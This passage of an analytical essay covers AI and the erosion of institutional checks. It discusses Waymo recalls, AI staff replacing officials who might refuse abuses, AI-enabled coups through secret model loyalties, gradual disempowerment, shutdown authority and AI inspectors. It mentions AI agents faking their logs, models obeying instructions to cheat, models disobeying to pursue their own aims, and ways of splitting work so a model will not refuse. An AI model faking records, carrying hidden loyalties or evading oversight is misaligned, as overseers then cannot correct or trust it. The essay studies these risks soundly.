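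The department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May. Waymo had taken corrective steps and recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, as Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026) reports. Further incidents showed that these measures had not solved the problem, and the regulator stepped in again. The ban will stay until Waymo shows it has taken effective action. By the end of November Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of them still without a fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

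Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers. It reports that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). The company did the analysis itself, but outsiders can compare it with police records.

A car can be safer than a human driver overall and still mishandle roadworks, so the average is compatible with the freeway restriction. Even 270 million miles provide little evidence about deaths, the rarest harm. Roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles of driving in the United States, so human drivers would average only three or four deaths over that distance.

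### Harm that never reaches a court

Waymo's mistakes were small enough that the regulator could let the company try a fix, watch it fail and demand another. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, there would be no second attempt. Governments can pay for some disasters that would bankrupt insurers, but Trout and colleagues accept that no institution can insure against human extinction.

Other harms are spread too thinly for individual lawsuits. If a chatbot's bad financial advice costs each of 100 million users $5, the total is $500 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer to recover $5. Joint lawsuits and attorneys general can deal with some of these cases if somebody notices the pattern.

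People may also never learn that an AI system harmed them. A job applicant rejected by hiring software may assume someone else was better qualified, and a bank may blame hackers for a security hole that its own AI agent created. Trout and colleagues warn that without proper technical logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the underlying model or the customer's setup caused a loss. This is even harder when an AI system fakes its logs, as the Hugging Face agents did.

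## Do the checks hold when AI does the institutions' work?

Courts, regulators and auditors act through employees, who sometimes refuse an order. In September 1972 an aide to President Nixon gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax agency, a list of several hundred people who worked for or gave money to Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing, and Walters then locked it in a safe.

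A leader's order takes effect only if other people carry it out, and any of them can refuse, delay, resign or tell someone, even if no court or inspector intervenes. In *Liberty by Design* (2025), the programmer Jordan Fisher lists more than two dozen unwritten restraints of this kind. For example, a conspiracy becomes harder to maintain as more people join it, and most soldiers would not fire on civilians even under a direct order. Fisher points out that the written rules developed alongside these restraints. The rules may not be enough by themselves once AI systems replace the staff.

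### The same order, with and without people

Suppose a president orders the tax agency to audit 500 donors to the opposition party, and the work needs 40 employees.

| Stage | Agency staffed by people | Agency staffed by obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| The list arrives | An official recognises some names and asks for a legal opinion | Agents open 500 files |
| The audits begin | Some auditors see no grounds for a case and work slowly or resign | Agents search every file until they find a mistake |
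| Colleagues talk | Two auditors discover over lunch that all their cases are donors to one party | Each agent sees one file and has no reason to compare it with others |
| Word gets out | Someone calls a journalist or an inspector | Nobody outside the president's office knows |

If each of the 40 employees has a 5% chance of reporting the order, and they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If AI agents take over 30 of the jobs, that chance rises to 60%. With four employees left it is 81%, and the president could choose those four himself. The check therefore weakens long before the agency is fully automated. Even if the agents' model had a 5% chance of objecting, the agents would add little to the chance of a report, because copies of one model will mostly make the same choice.

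People are an unreliable check too. If there is a 30% chance that everyone in the office is too afraid to speak up, the chance that nobody reports the order rises from 13% to 39%. In October 1973 the two most senior officials in the Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Nixon, but the next in line dismissed him. Their refusal helped cause a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

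One experiment gives some reason to expect AI to be more obedient than people. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis and colleagues had people and language models report die rolls on someone else's behalf, where higher numbers earned more money. The models were much more likely than the people to follow an instruction to cheat outright. The result may not carry over to persecuting the opposition, which is far more serious than lying about dice, because developers train their models harder against serious crimes.

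### Seizing power with fewer accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways a small group could use AI to take over a country. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government and army later adopt. Or a few people could have sole use of a model far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. The plotters wouldn't need to automate a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

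These routes call for different checks. An inspector who can read an AI system's instructions might see that it has been told to obey one man. A secret loyalty would be much harder to find, because the model would behave normally until the plotters needed it. Only auditors with deep access to the model and its training would have much chance of finding it. Sole use of a powerful model is easiest to hide before the model is released, when most outside checks haven't begun.

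Fisher adds that AI would remove two of the disadvantages of dictatorship. Dictators need loyal followers, and the most capable people often refuse to serve them. Dictators also make their countries poorer and weaker by mistreating the people who do the work. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a quarter of Cambodia's population, which crippled the country's ability to fight, and then lost to a Vietnamese invasion. A ruler with capable AI staff and an automated economy would have less to fear from either problem.

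Fisher concludes that dictatorship is the default outcome unless people act. The history supports the weaker claim that rulers have needed other people's cooperation and have sometimes failed without it. For his conclusion to hold, AI must also replace nearly everyone whose refusal matters, and one person must gain control of it before rivals with their own AI can respond, a kind of coup that nobody has yet carried out.

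### When a government no longer needs its people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower loss that requires no plot. Like Ball, they start from the point that a government has had a reason to look after its soldiers, workers and taxpayers because it depends on them. For instance, states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. If machines do most of the work and their owners pay most of the tax, a government loses much of that reason, even if elections continue.

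A government could tax the profits of AI and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem but worsen the political one, since citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They also doubt that the economy, culture and government would keep one another in check, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

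The best evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Their governments can often ignore the public and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it remained a democracy as it grew rich. Needing taxpayers seems to be one support for democracy among several. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody.

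The timing is uncertain too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume that technological progress continues uninterrupted. A slow change should give voters time to object, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will push companies and countries to hand over more work to AI, because those that hold back will lose out to those that don't. They want researchers to track measures such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, which would at least show whether the process is under way. They admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for stopping it.

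If they are right, even a well-designed check could disappear because nobody powerful has a reason to keep it. The Intelligence Curse, a series of online essays, concludes that institutional reforms alone won't be stable once people lose their economic value. It recommends building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and spreading ownership of AI widely. This would preserve people's bargaining power for a while; the essays predict that human workers will keep their advantages for "at least a few years". Spreading powerful AI also gives it to criminals, so the essays also call for better defences against engineered diseases and hacking.

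### Losing the ability to object

Staff who keep their jobs may still become worse at noticing abuses. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions". By civic institutions they mean fields such as law, universities and journalism, with their shared norms and purposes. They argue that AI damages these institutions in three ways.

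People lose expertise when they hand skilled work to AI and stop practising it. AI also speeds up decisions, removing the pauses in which somebody would have stopped to think or argue, and isolates colleagues by replacing their dealings with one another. At the tax agency, an auditor who has never built a case herself may not recognise a baseless one. If software assigns and closes the cases, there may be no meeting where she could object, and she may never compare files with another auditor over lunch.

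Some direct evidence suggests that people lose skill when they work with AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found precancerous growths 28% of the time before the centres introduced it and 22% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could also explain some of the fall.

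It is harder to measure whether AI suppresses useful arguments or isolates colleagues. For these claims, Hartzog and Silbey draw on older sociology, which holds that institutions earn their legitimacy through everyday dealings between people. This theory makes the danger plausible but doesn't establish how large it is. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises Hartzog and Silbey's article but thinks its criticism applies to current approaches to AI, not to every possible one. A favourable reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, acknowledges that even someone unenthusiastic about AI may find a lot to disagree with in the article.

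"Death sentence" also understates the choices that organisations can still make. The tax agency could have its auditors handle some cases without AI, so that they keep their skills, and hold a weekly meeting about unusual cases. Both would take time, and agencies usually buy AI to save time.

### Training AI to refuse

If AI replaces the people who might have refused, developers could train the AI to refuse instead. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets out how they should behave. It says that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and it asks Claude to withhold its own, even from Anthropic. To judge whether someone's power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether they are gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

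A model that refused reliably could be a stronger check than human staff. It would refuse in all 40 jobs at once, and unlike staff, it would have no pension for the president to threaten. But it has to recognise the abuse first. An agent given one donor's file and a plausible reason for the audit has no grounds to refuse, so a commander can avoid refusals by dividing the work into pieces that look innocent.

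He can also have the model changed. In a story by Fisher, a military AI keeps refusing orders it considers unethical. A general threatens the developer, which needs the government's money, and the few people able to retrain the model remove its ethical limits without anyone else noticing. A real dispute has already raised part of this problem. In February 2026, the Defense Department fought with Anthropic because the company would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models and allows for specialised models that don't fully fit it.

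An AI that may refuse orders is a check on its commanders, but people then have to trust its judgement. For example, a lawful investigation of opposition donors who evade tax could look much like persecution. A human auditor who mistakes one for the other delays a few cases, but a model making the same mistake could stop the whole agency. A model with aims of its own might also disobey to pursue them and claim to be acting on conscience. Letting it decide which orders are legitimate gives AI some of the authority that was at issue in the November 2026 dispute over human control.

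Anthropic tries to limit this risk by asking Claude to act like a conscientious objector. Claude may decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down or retrained. People can overrule a refusal, which limits the harm if Claude is mistaken, but a president with bad intentions can also overrule it by switching to a more obedient model. Claude can refuse, as Walters did, but the constitution asks it, at least for now, not to report wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation.

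An agency could make an AI's refusals more useful by sending a record of each one to an inspector the president can't dismiss. It could also require that inspector's consent before anyone retrains or replaces the model. Each refusal would then alert people, who would decide whether it was justified.

### Who holds the switch?

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that rules against resisting shutdown don't specify who may shut a system down. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act when they should. This definition comes close to combining access, skill, authority and incentive, with particular emphasis on acting in time.

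They want every organisation that builds, funds, regulates or uses advanced AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and evidence that someone has used or tested a power to stop the system. An organisation that has never done either should say so. If the tax agency replied only that its "oversight committee" monitors AI, that answer would fail. The agency would have to name the official who can halt the audits and say when she last did so or practised doing so.

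Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a register of AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date. They cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents running, though they call it rough because it was done for a company that sells control tools. With a register, somebody at the tax agency would have to state the purpose of the agents auditing the 500 donors under their own name. That person might write "reviewing high-risk returns", so an inspector would still have to compare the stated purpose with the files.

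Publishing names works best on people who fear the consequences. A president whose party controls Congress might willingly sign the order himself. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that voluntary arrangements constrain people least in the most important cases, and that lasting oversight will need laws. Legal powers may not be enough either. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had raised concerns for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they might benefit if organisations adopted their proposals.

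For actions that nobody can undo, they would require two people to approve. A few independent people could restore much of the protection that a large staff once gave. If the audits needed three signatures, and each signatory had a 50% chance of refusing, the order would fail about 87% of the time, which matches the chance that at least one of the 40 employees would have reported it. If the president picked signatories who each had only a 5% chance of refusing, the order would fail 14% of the time.

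The software also has to enforce the rule. If an engineer can start the audits without the signatures, the signatories are only giving advice. Somebody must also decide which actions are serious enough to require signatures. A single order for 500 politically selected audits might qualify, but the same audits ordered one at a time might not. And if officials have to approve hundreds of actions a day, they will soon approve them without reading them.

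### A fourth power

Independent keyholders have to come from somewhere the president doesn't control. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes spreading power more widely by treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses. It argues that the law should treat such systems as holders of power in their own right because they already screen job applicants, decide on loans and control what information people see. It doesn't claim that AI is conscious or should have legal personhood.

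They distinguish five kinds of power: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative (over the stories people believe), authoritative and physical. They would use constitutional ideas such as federalism and the separation of powers to let the four actors check one another. Mapping power this way can reveal a concentration that a law about one product would miss. Suppose the company that runs the tax agency's AI also runs the army's drones and the country's most popular news service. Each role might look acceptable alone, but together they would give the company authoritative, physical and narrative power.

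AI fits the fourth role awkwardly, though, because it lacks the independence Madison wanted for each branch. An AI system's developer can retrain it, and its owner can switch it off, so its power usually belongs to a company or a state. If the law treats the system as a separate actor, the people behind it may more easily blame it. If the system did become independent enough to check the government, people would again have to trust its judgement. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also assume a liberal democracy that can already distribute power, so their design would offer little help after a coup.

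### The case for AI inspectors

Fisher warns of the danger but also argues that AI could make institutions stronger. US government agencies have inspectors general, who report illegal activity to Congress, but a small office can't read everything a large agency does. If the tax agency carried out 150,000 audits a year and an inspector sampled 1% of them, the inspector would see about five of the 500 donors and probably notice nothing. An AI inspector could compare every audit with public records of political donations and find the pattern in a day.

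Fisher proposes giving Congress AI systems as capable as the president's, with equal total computing power. These systems could read every instruction, output and reasoning record of the AI that government agencies use. If they found a serious abuse, Congress could stop paying for the executive's computing. AI could also inspect developers and, if it found nothing wrong, erase what it had seen, which would reduce the risk that auditors leak trade secrets. Vaid's AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat, so we can reasonably hope for cheap and thorough review.

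The plan depends on who controls the inspectors. They need complete and accurate records, and an agency ordered to hide something might not supply them. Their model must also have no hidden loyalty. If one developer supplied models to both Congress and the president, a flaw or a secret instruction could affect both.

Fisher recognises that people can't use an AI they don't trust to find out whether AI is trustworthy. He would start with systems that people built and audited while human staff could still object or report problems, then use each trusted system to check the next. Several independent chains of these systems would inspect one another, much as Drexler wants AI systems with different roles to do. Fisher thinks the arrangement would then fail only if every chain failed at once. That is more likely than it sounds, because models from different companies share many mistakes. The first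 trusted systems also have to be in place before AI takes over the work of building AI, and developers already use AI for part of that work.

Even if the inspectors were perfect, Congress would still have to decide what to do with their findings. If the president's party held the majority, its leaders might ignore the report on the 500 audits. An opposition majority might hesitate to cut off the tax agency's computing, because that would also stop refunds to millions of people. AI can provide much of the access and skill that legislators lack, but it can't make them want to restrain their own side. The same systems could also search citizens' private messages for political opponents to audit. Before buying them, a legislature would need to decide who may give them instructions, who may replace them and who receives their reports.
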